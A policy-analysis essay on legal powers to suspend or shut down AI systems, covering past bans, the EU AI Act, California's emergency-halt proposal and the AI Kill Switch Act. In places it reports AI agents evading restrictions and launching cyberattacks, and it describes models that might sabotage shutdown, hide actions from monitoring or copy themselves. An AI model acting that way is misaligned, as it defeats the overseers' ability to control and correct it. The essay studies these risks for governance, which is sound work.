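One hypothesis is that a stop ends quickly when the remedy is a notice or a setting, and slowly or never when an authority wants proof of safety or the operator won't cooperate. Most of the cases fit this hypothesis. Of the nine stops that ended with conditions met, eight lasted less than eleven weeks, and in six of those eight the operator mainly supplied notices, settings or other limits on the product. Cruise, which had to satisfy the California DMV that it had corrected its problems, never got its permits back. Pony.ai made its repair immediately but did not quickly get its driverless permit back either.

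Meta's two training delays show that the remedy alone doesn't determine how long a suspension lasts. The company made similar changes each time, mostly to notices and opt-outs, but the halt lasted 59 days in Brazil and eleven months in the EU. Brazil's ANPD let training resume and left the main legal question for later, whereas the Irish regulator first sought a common European position on it. Apple's dispute with the European Commission suggests that the burden a remedy puts on the company matters too.

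The order against Fable 5 is another exception. The US government feared serious cyberattacks but settled for some promises and a classifier aimed at one bypass. It did not demand proof that nobody could defeat the safeguards, which Anthropic probably couldn't have given. So a fear of grave harm doesn't always lead to a long suspension, because officials may accept a narrower remedy than the danger seems to call for.

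An operator's willingness to cooperate can also change. X had not satisfied Malaysia before the block but agreed to new safeguards within two weeks of it. In Ireland, X refused two requests about its training data, then accepted limits when the regulator took it to court. DeepSeek had less reason to cooperate in Italy if, as it claimed, it had no plans for that market.

There is less evidence that demands for proof of safety cause long stops. The clearest examples all involve self-driving car companies regulated by the same California department, while most of the suspensions that ended quickly involved chatbots or training data. The physical danger of cars might explain the difference. Waymo's restriction was only a week old on 18 November, so it can't yet be counted as a slow case.

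A Brazilian dispute with TikTok, though not mainly about AI, offers a limited comparison with the Meta case because the ANPD handled both. The ANPD found that TikTok's plan to protect children's data lacked clear measures of whether its safeguards worked, and TikTok submitted a new plan in May 2025. The dispute continued until at least August 2026, when the ANPD fined TikTok's owner, ByteDance, R$153.7 million and ordered it to carry out a compliance plan, according to *Brazil fines TikTok owner $29.8M for processing data of minors* (De Andres, 2026). The ANPD had accepted Meta's promised safeguards much faster. This may be because demanding evidence of effectiveness takes longer, but the two companies' conduct also differed.

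The cases are few and are not a random sample. They became known because an authority announced them, a company complained or a journalist found out. The typical stop could be shorter than these, because a delay may never become public if a company quietly corrects a privacy notice before launch. It could also be longer, because products that companies quietly abandon go uncounted.

Lifting a suspension shows that the authority was satisfied, but the risk may remain. Italy, for example, let ChatGPT return with an age gate that was easy to bypass. Operators can also be wrong about their own repairs. In 2026, Waymo and OpenAI both had similar failures within months of making fixes.

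## Legal powers to stop an AI system, and the gap for frontier development

The California DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways within a week after they drove into freeway construction again in November 2026. No government issued an order when an OpenAI agent got past its restrictions for a second time that September. The DMV had a law that covered its problem, but no American law clearly lets an agency halt the training of an AI model. Almost every authority that has stopped an AI system since 2018 relied on a law written for some other purpose.

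### What the existing powers attach to

| Power | Trigger | Proof needed | Speed | Review | Reach into training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City ordinance | A council vote | None beyond the vote | Applies from its start date | Repeal, or a lawsuit | None |
| GDPR, Article 58 | A breach of data protection law | The authority's own finding, sometimes provisional | Can be immediate | National courts | Personal data used in training |
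| GDPR, Article 66 | An urgent need to protect people's rights | The authority's judgment that the case is exceptional | Immediate, for up to three months | National courts | The same, in one country |
| California vehicle permits | Unsafe cars, or misleading reports about them | The DMV's own determination | Can be immediate | A hearing within weeks | Tests on public roads |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | An unfair or deceptive practice | For unfairness, substantial injury that consumers can't avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Usually years | Federal courts | Deletion of models built on misused data |
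| Export controls | A risk to national security or foreign policy | The Commerce Department's own determination | Immediate | Very limited | Foreign staff, and chips sold abroad |

The fast powers all let an authority issue an order on its own finding, and the order takes effect before the company can contest it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, however, normally has to persuade a judge or get the company to settle, although it can ask a court for a quicker preliminary injunction.

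Article 58 of the GDPR allows a data protection authority to impose a temporary or definitive limit on processing, including a ban. Italy used this power against ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Article 66 allows an authority that is not leading a case to act when it thinks it cannot wait for the lead authority. These measures apply only in the acting authority's own country and lapse after three months at most, unless European regulators jointly adopt longer-lasting ones. The Rome judgment that annulled OpenAI's fine left this emergency route open.

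Export controls give a company the least protection. The 2018 act that authorizes them exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers, as Legion LegalTech did over Fable 5, but it has fewer grounds for a challenge than against most other agencies.

### The Rite Aid order

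The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the main American example of a consumer protection agency stopping a company from using an AI system. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its stores to spot people it suspected of theft. The software alerted staff when it found a match, and they might then follow the customer, search them or call the police.

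According to the FTC's complaint, the software produced thousands of false matches. Over five days, it sent more than 900 alerts for a single image, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. The FTC said false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas, and that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it.

Rite Aid settled in December 2023, agreeing not to use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years and to delete the images it had collected, along with any models or algorithms built from them. The five-year restriction was a moratorium, though newspapers called it a ban. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the technology in the shops concerned more than three years earlier.

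The FTC issued the order in response to years of documented harm, after Rite Aid said it had already ended the practice. The order's main effect was to keep Rite Aid from starting again, and the company closed its last shops in October 2025, less than two years into the moratorium. An agency that needs this much evidence of harm before it can act is poorly placed to prevent a danger that nobody has seen before.

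### Why training falls outside these laws

OpenAI's agents showed that a model can do damage before its release, and a thief could also steal its weights. None of the laws in the table was written for these dangers. A city ordinance governs the city's own departments, a vehicle permit governs cars on public roads, and consumer protection law covers harm to consumers. Data protection law protects the people described in the data, regardless of what the model can do.

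Three of the powers could still apply to training indirectly. Data protection authorities have already delayed Meta's training in Ireland and Brazil. But a developer can comply by removing the disputed data and continuing to train. The riskiest stage may need very little personal data, because a model learning to write code or use a browser can practise on artificial tasks. An order under the GDPR would therefore be a poor way to stop that stage.

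The FTC can order a company to delete a finished model because of how the company handled the training data. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures after misleading those customers about the feature. This remedy is severe, but the FTC can use it only if the company has engaged in a deceptive or unfair practice, and a developer that has been honest about its data may not have done so.

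Export controls can bar foreign employees from working with a model's weights, as the June order did, and can keep advanced chips from developers abroad. But an American company whose staff are all citizens or permanent residents could keep training its models. The powers that come closest to stopping training therefore depend on whose data a developer uses or whom it employs, which have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

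### The EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs. It also forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for kidnap victims or preventing a terrorist attack. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Like San Francisco's ban, these rules restrict uses, so a developer can train a powerful model without breaking them.

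The second kind of power concerns general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for their developers, mostly through its AI Office. It would normally reach a restriction in stages:

1. The AI Office learns of a possible problem. A panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.
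2. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
3. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. It needs one of two grounds: the documents were not enough to judge whether the developer obeyed the law, or the office is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including source code.
4. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
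5. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the developer comply with its legal duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The word "request" understates this power, because a developer that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides, though the Commission can skip this step in an emergency. EU courts can review the decision.

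The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the text sets no such condition for withdrawing the model, which is the harsher measure, and requires only that a request be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate, but nobody has tested this in court.

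The Commission probably could not use Article 93 to stop a training run. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still in development. The wording of Article 93 also suggests that it applies to models on the market, since a company can't withdraw or recall a model it has never released.

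However, Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. Developers must also notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the compute threshold, which may be before training ends. The Commission could perhaps use these duties to demand better safeguards during training from a developer that already sells models in Europe. A demand to stop training would be much harder to justify, given the exclusion for development.

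No restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 appears to have become public by late November 2026. The power was less than four months old by then, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how willing the Commission is to use it.

### Britain and China

Britain has no law that lets officials halt a frontier model because it is dangerous. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot order a company to withdraw one. Like its European counterparts, the British data protection regulator can stop a company from processing personal data, which gives it indirect power over training.

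China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are stricter about services offered to the public. Providers whose services could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment, and officials can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct violations. But the rules exclude companies that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. Chinese officials may have other ways to put pressure on a developer, but these rules leave the same gap as the European law.

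### What American law requires, and what it doesn't let officials stop

Federal review of new models remains voluntary under the June 2026 executive order, although officials have hinted at export controls for companies that don't take part.

The main state law is California's SB 53, passed in 2025. According to AGORA's summary, large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for their models. The California Legislature's text of the law also requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is unusual because officials may learn of a danger inside the company before anything goes on sale, but the law gives them no power to act on it.

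Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the codified text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that the threshold for reporting is high, mostly requiring death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside testing and materially raises catastrophic risk. Most of the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, so it is unclear how many the companies had to report.

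California's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks these rules. He can also sue under other laws, and in November he sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Such a lawsuit may make a company more careful, but it starts after the damage has been done.

New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and has a shorter reporting period of 72 hours. CalMatters describes the New York law and one in Illinois as similar to California's, which it says requires transparency rather than imposing regulatory control. By that description, all three states can punish a developer for failing to publish or report, but none can order a developer to stop a model it has reported honestly.

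California nearly enacted a tougher law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model and to keep the ability to shut it down, according to a California Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. After the cyberattacks of summer 2026, he ordered state agencies to work out how to require some of the same measures.

### California's proposal for emergency halts

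The result was a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November 2026. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom released it two days later and said the state should have the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

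Under the proposal, the developer must try to contain a problem first, and the state steps in only if the developer cannot or will not. Officials could halt a model on "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a summary of a news agency's account. The exact wording of a statute would matter a great deal, because compelling evidence is a much higher bar than a credible reason for concern.

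An order would take effect immediately and stay in force while the developer challenged it, unless a court granted a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened. These terms address several complaints about the June order against Fable 5, for which there was no published standard for imposing or lifting the order.

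The proposal also appears to cover training. Developers would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers that include halting training runs and disabling autonomous agents, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Independent testers would regularly check that the procedures work and that a model can't resist them or copy itself elsewhere. A separate power would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automated AI research, which would give officials some warning before they decide on a cap.

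Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists further recommendations that would help officials decide when to act. Developers would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state would license the auditors who test models and might assign them to companies, so that developers would no longer choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told state senators in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers.

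None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". It is also unclear how California would enforce a halt on computers in another state, though it would have considerable influence over companies based in San Francisco.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and other federal bills

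Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, restrict or shut down their own systems, and would let the secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes the terms in detail. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Examples include:

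- a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down
- a system that hides its actions from monitoring, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights
- unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage

The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first cut the system's computing power or disable one ability. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and later go to a federal appeals court in Washington, but the request would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the bill covers, would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days.

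The bill's definitions exclude much of frontier development. It covers a system only if the system cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, the company offers it to outside users, and the company earns at least $500 million a year from it. A model still in training earns nothing, so it appears to fall outside the bill however dangerous it is. The emergency provisions mostly concern behaviour outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, took place during an evaluation and partly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

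The AI Kill Switch Act was still under consideration in mid-September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and no vote on it has been publicly reported since. The same article describes the Frontier Act, another bipartisan bill from July, which would go further by letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk".

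| Proposal | Who could order a halt | Trigger | Could it stop training? | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's November report | State officials | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing control | Apparently | Recommendation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed incident | Apparently not, for an unreleased model | Introduced in July |
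| Frontier Act | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Yes | Introduced in July, since revised |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent danger of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Doubtful | Not introduced |

On 19 November three members of the House published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would create emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that phrases like this one state a judgment without naming the evidence that would satisfy it. This criticism is fair. The Kill Switch Act avoids the problem by listing incidents, but the next dangerous event may not be on the list.

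Two other bills would apply even without an emergency. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy before deploying it (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). This requirement is close to a permit and would shift the burden of acting to the developer. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that would permanently ban developing "superintelligence", which they define partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance.

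Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained, would restrict the government more than the other proposals. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control, and involve more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use on its own. The draft would also override state rules on public risk disclosures, audits and incident reports.

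### The case for a dedicated power

A dedicated power to stop AI development would cover training and internal use, where a developer can now continue even if officials have strong evidence of danger. Developers have stopped voluntarily, as OpenAI did in September, but a company in a close race may not, and nobody can currently force it to.

Governments have also acted without such a law. In June the Commerce Department used export controls instead. A statute could define what triggers an order, require the mildest sufficient measure and guarantee the company a hearing. Developers might reasonably prefer that to an improvised order. Anthropic's draft suggests that at least one does, though the company has an obvious interest in making orders against itself harder to get.

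### Abuse, error and delay

Critics fear that politicians would misuse the power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, said a federal kill switch was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency (Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026)). The fear is plausible, because the June order hit a company already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and the California governor promoting shutdown authority is a likely presidential candidate.

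Requiring officials to ask a judge first, as Anthropic proposes, would make the power harder to abuse. The delay might be short, since a federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours. The high threshold is a bigger problem. Officials would have to show an imminent danger of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and none of the publicly known incidents of 2026 came near that. A judge applying the draft might therefore have refused to halt any of the models involved, even though OpenAI thought some of them were dangerous enough to stop.

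Error is harder to prevent by law, because real catastrophes should be rare. Suppose officials receive 100 serious warnings and one is a real emergency. If their assessment catches 95% of real emergencies and wrongly confirms only 5% of false alarms, they will still order about five needless halts for each justified one. A good emergency law therefore has to limit the harm that needless halts do, which is an argument for partial measures, short orders and quick review.

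This consideration favours a power to stop training more than a power to withdraw products. Customers lose the service immediately when a government shuts down a widely used model. A paused training run leaves the developer's computers idle, but the developer can usually resume from a saved copy, as OpenAI's two restarts in 2026 suggest. The loss would grow if the halt lasted for months, particularly if foreign rivals kept going.

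Thierer also warned of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the government requires and no more. That could happen under California's plan for state standards. The objection is weaker against a power to shut models down without such standards, because that power gives companies little reason to test less.

Delay may be the most practical difficulty. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it, by which time an agent could have done most of its damage. California's proposed deadline of 48 hours, or 24 for an imminent catastrophe, is better. But Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its break-ins, and a reporting deadline doesn't help until the company notices an incident. To detect incidents sooner, officials would need monitoring inside the companies or auditors with continuous access, which several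 proposals include.

An order may also come too late to work. According to Al Bayan, the California report concedes that a model already running on independent outside servers is hard to disable. This applies most clearly to models whose weights anyone can download, and to stolen weights. Officials' only realistic chance to intervene in those cases is before the release or theft, while the model is still on its developer's computers.

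## Do these cases support precaution toward frontier models?

The cases since 2018 can support two opposite arguments. A supporter of precaution could argue:

1. Governments and companies have stopped AI systems while the harm was still uncertain.
2. The stops changed what the operators did.
3. The stops cost little, and officials could reverse them.
4. Frontier models are similar enough to those systems.
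5. Precaution toward frontier models is therefore feasible and affordable.

A sceptic could argue:

1. Police and users evaded the stops, politicians repealed them, or substitutes filled the gap.
2. The incentives to carry on are stronger for frontier models.
3. Precaution toward frontier models will therefore fail or be merely symbolic.

### What the stops achieved, and why they were cheap

Governments acted under uncertainty less often than the number of cases suggests. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over abuse that was already well documented, and Italy mostly accused OpenAI of ongoing violations. San Francisco's facial recognition ban, Waymo's freeway restriction and the order against Fable 5 are better examples of action under uncertainty. Even in those cases, officials could describe the harm they feared and had seen something like it before.

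Nobody has seen a model escape human control with catastrophic results, so a regulator who halted training to prevent that would have much less evidence to act on. A defender of the halt could answer that the precautionary principle exists for exactly this situation, and that the break-ins of 2026 made the fear more concrete. This argument is good for cyberattacks but weaker for the worst outcomes, which would require much more than a break-in.

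The bans and suspensions also led companies to change their conduct, mostly by adding notices, opt-outs and age checks. Deeper changes, such as X's deletion of posts and Cruise's software recall, were rarer. As far as outsiders know, no government order has made a developer retrain or abandon a frontier model. Officials have rarely asked for that, so the cases don't show whether such an order would work.

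The claim that halts cause little disruption has the most serious problem. Italy's block on ChatGPT and the June order caused most users little disruption largely because they had alternatives. A halt that left no alternatives would protect people better against a danger common to all frontier models, but it would also be far more disruptive, and none of the cases provides a figure for that disruption. A supporter of precaution therefore can't assume that a halt strict enough to provide this protection would disrupt users as little as these two did.

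A suspension can protect people well with few downsides when the danger comes from one company's product, as it did with Cruise. But lifting a suspension may not undo its effects. General Motors ended Cruise's robotaxi business before the company got its permits back.

### Whether evasion made the bans symbolic

The sceptic is right that people evaded many of the bans and suspensions, but usually only in part. San Francisco's ban probably stopped most routine facial recognition searches, which would make it more than symbolic. Most of the city bans still stand, and several suspensions ended because the operator did what the regulator wanted. However, the city bans limited police use of facial recognition only in some places, and it kept growing nationally.

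The philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog cited the early bans in San Francisco, Somerville, Berkeley and Oakland as proof that society "does not have to allow the spread of new technology that endangers our privacy". A year after San Francisco's ban, in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), they acknowledged that Clearview AI was eager to take the business that larger companies had given up. They supported a federal bill that would have banned federal use and withheld some funding from state and local police forces without moratoria of their own. Congress didn't pass it, so nobody knows whether a national rule would have prevented the substitution that weakened local ones.

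Advocates' case for a ban also depends on facial recognition being unusual. Hartzog and Selinger's *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* calls it the most uniquely dangerous surveillance mechanism ever invented. An essay posted by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, accepts that rules are enough when they can keep a technology's harms to a reasonable level. It argues that they can't do this for facial recognition, because its most popular benefits require the pervasive surveillance that makes it dangerous. Hartzog's *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* adds that even harmless uses make mass surveillance more likely by getting people used to the technology.

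Only part of this reasoning applies to frontier models. Someone who uses a model to draft a letter doesn't need its ability to attack computers, so rules could in principle restrict that ability and still allow letter-writing. Cybersecurity is a harder case, because defenders and attackers use the same skill to find security flaws. The point about normalisation applies more directly, since a model becomes harder to withdraw once companies have built it into their work.

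Users can also replace a banned system with a different technology. An essay published by NCRC, an American coalition of community groups, warned that a ban on facial recognition would make no difference if surveillance systems identified people by their smartphones instead. A government that restricts one training method could have the same problem if developers achieve the same capabilities with another.

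### Restraint in other technologies

The sceptic is probably right about incentives. Microsoft had no US police customers to lose when it ruled out selling them facial recognition, whereas a frontier developer that stops for long gives up its main business. Governments also have reasons to continue. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likens a confrontation between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

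People have sometimes held back from developing technologies despite strong incentives. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists technologies that people delayed or abandoned although many thought them inevitable. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons, and treaties ended Vietnam-era attempts to control the weather. Maas thinks historians underestimate restraint because unbuilt weapons are much harder to remember.

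Some of Maas's examples are weaker precedents than others. He attributes the electric car's early decline to its less masculine image and to a taste for touring, but poor batteries would explain it at least as well. Some governments abandoned weapons because of cost or infighting, and nobody can count on those causes when restraint is needed. Maas says that many of the roughly 160 candidates on his longer list need much more analysis. He also warns that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier elsewhere, such as a long period of development without profitable products.

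In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), AI researcher Katja Grace gives examples with more obvious economic value, including nuclear energy, human cloning and genetic engineering. She also says that US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. If she is right, caution can hold back a valuable technology for decades. But the example undermines the claim that precaution does little harm. A vaccine might have failed anyway, so the number of those deaths caused by the ban is unknown, but it could be large.

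Grace also disputes the idea that rivals must race. In one of her models, two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building uses up one unit. If there is a disaster, both players lose ten, and if there isn't, a player who builds alone takes ten from the other. Suppose there is a 50% chance of disaster if either player builds. Building alone then has an even chance of gaining nine or losing eleven, an average loss of one, so it is better not to build if the other player doesn't. If the other player does build, joining in loses six on average and holding back loses ten, so each player's best choice is to do what the other does.

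These results depend on the chance of disaster. With the same payoffs, building alone is profitable if the chance is below 45%, which brings back the ordinary arms race. Above 90%, neither player should build, regardless of what the other does. Between those levels, both can safely hold back if each trusts the other to do so, which is a reason to want pauses that outsiders can verify. Grace made up the payoffs, so the percentages are not estimates of the real danger. But the model shows that a developer's incentive to race depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the technology is.

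Grace quotes several sceptics of slowing AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide unless research effectively stops. This could be true even if AI were delayed by decades. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the more troubling objection that if the leading developers held back, another developer would cause the same catastrophe perhaps a year later.

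The researcher Steven Byrnes expected regulation to fail because politicians and voters like the jobs and cures that research brings. He also thought the attempt would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. This prediction looks less convincing now that the head of a leading developer has asked for a power to block its own products, though he may not accept a long halt.

### Five differences between past cases and frontier models

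Past bans and suspensions mostly left development alone, so they are weak precedents for halting it. On balance, this weakens the case for precaution based on precedent. A cap on training compute would also need regular tightening. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, so developers could reach the same ability under a much lower cap.

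Geography further weakens the comparison with frontier models. San Francisco can protect residents from its own police whatever Los Angeles does, but a dangerous enough model could harm people everywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concludes that preventing such a model requires worldwide enforcement. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes what this might involve. Governments would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track chip production so that new chips went only to those centres, and restrict research that could undermine the limits.

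None of the cases since 2018 resembles that. The June order took two models offline worldwide, but only because their developer was American and couldn't sort its users by nationality. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* draws lessons from four older international arrangements, but acknowledges that no existing regime governs computing in the way it proposes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites another obstacle that Boudreaux and colleagues identified: rivals won't see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

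Past suspensions tended to end once the operator supplied a notice or a setting that somebody could check. There is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe, which undermines the claim that precautionary restrictions on these models would be easy to reverse.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined this problem for treaties. He found that a good condition for relaxing a limit should track the real risk and be easy to verify, but that these aims usually conflict. None of the agreements he surveyed, which covered weapons, climate and the ozone layer, specified when its purpose would be complete and the whole treaty could end. He recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at the start would state the conditions for safe development. This is sensible if nobody yet knows the right conditions, but Finke acknowledges that developers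 might spend the period preparing to expand as soon as it ended.

Companies' own promises can be even vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one developer for promising to "pause development when necessary" without saying precisely what would trigger a pause.

The possibility of irreversible harm is the best reason to be more cautious with frontier models than these cases suggest. Italy could let ChatGPT return with a weak age gate because it could ask for a better one later. But a government can't recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, or reverse a catastrophe.

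*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents an economic model in which a company learns about a technology's dangers both by expanding it and by waiting. Expansion can't be undone, while waiting delays the benefits. Restraint today therefore preserves the option of going no further if evidence of danger emerges. In the model, a regulator can get the best worst-case result by capping how fast the company expands and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. This supports slowing down more than it supports an outright ban, but the model has only one company, so it doesn't account for rivals taking over the work.

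Restraint can also cause irreversible losses. If a delayed model would have helped cure a disease, patients who could have been saved will die during the delay. And we can't infer how likely a catastrophe is from its being irreversible, or from any of the past bans and suspensions.

The clearest advantage that regulators of frontier models have is that only a few companies can build them, whereas police could buy facial recognition from many. If an order covered all of those companies, customers could not get the same ability elsewhere, at least for a while. That period may be short, since Finke puts American models only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

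Stopping only one developer wastes this advantage. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, said after the June order that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market", according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). He slightly overstates the point, because the most capable model may pose dangers that weaker ones don't. But Anthropic's tests suggest he was right in the case of the flaws Amazon reported.

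### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose a ban or suspension causes a loss of C and might prevent a loss of L. It is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing L by more than C/L. This leaves out every other effect, but it makes the disagreement easier to see.

The numbers in this example are invented. A three-month halt costs $2 billion, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, so the ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is 0.2%. If the halt permanently lowers the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.7%, the reduction of 0.3 percentage points is worth $3 billion, which is $1 billion more than the halt costs.

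Only what happens to those 0.3 points varies in the table. The table assumes that postponing a loss by one year is worth 3% of the loss.

| What the halt does (invented numbers) | Lasting change in the chance of loss | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the risk for good | −0.3 points | $3 billion | +$1 billion |
| Moves half of the risk to a rival | −0.15 points | $1.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
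| Hands the work to a careless rival, who adds 0.4 points | +0.1 points | −$1 billion | −$3 billion |
| Postpones the risk by a year, and nobody uses the time | None | $0.09 billion | −$1.91 billion |
| Postpones the risk by a year, in which researchers remove 80% of it | −0.24 points | $2.4 billion | +$0.4 billion |

A halt that only postpones the loss is worth almost nothing unless people use the time well. In this example, they would have to remove about two-thirds of the postponed risk to justify the cost. Grace argues that even a year or two could be valuable, because safety research would continue, public opinion could change and governments could find new opportunities to cooperate. Delay would be worth more if this work also reduced the risk that the halt didn't affect. But somebody has to do the work, and a company waiting for a halt to expire may prefer to design its next model.

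Competition can weaken the case for a halt more than delay can, because a careless rival that continues development may leave everyone worse off. Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause for this reason, but the argument doesn't apply to dangers that come only from a company's own agents.

People who fear human extinction would use a far larger value for L. If the loss were $1,000 trillion, the same halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that loss by two in a million. This does not settle the case for precaution, because nobody can measure so small a change, and a halt could just as easily raise the risk by the same amount. With losses that large, the cost of the halt hardly matters, and the argument is almost entirely about whether the halt lowers or raises the risk.

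Many opponents believe restrictions would make things worse, because the country that builds the most powerful AI first will gain a lasting advantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) replies that regulating development need not prevent research, and that countries that regulate early gain influence. It cites the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, and the government safety institutes that followed. The second reply is weaker than the first, because Britain's early start gave it little control. Its institute lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else in June 2026.

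### Amodei's proposal and its critics

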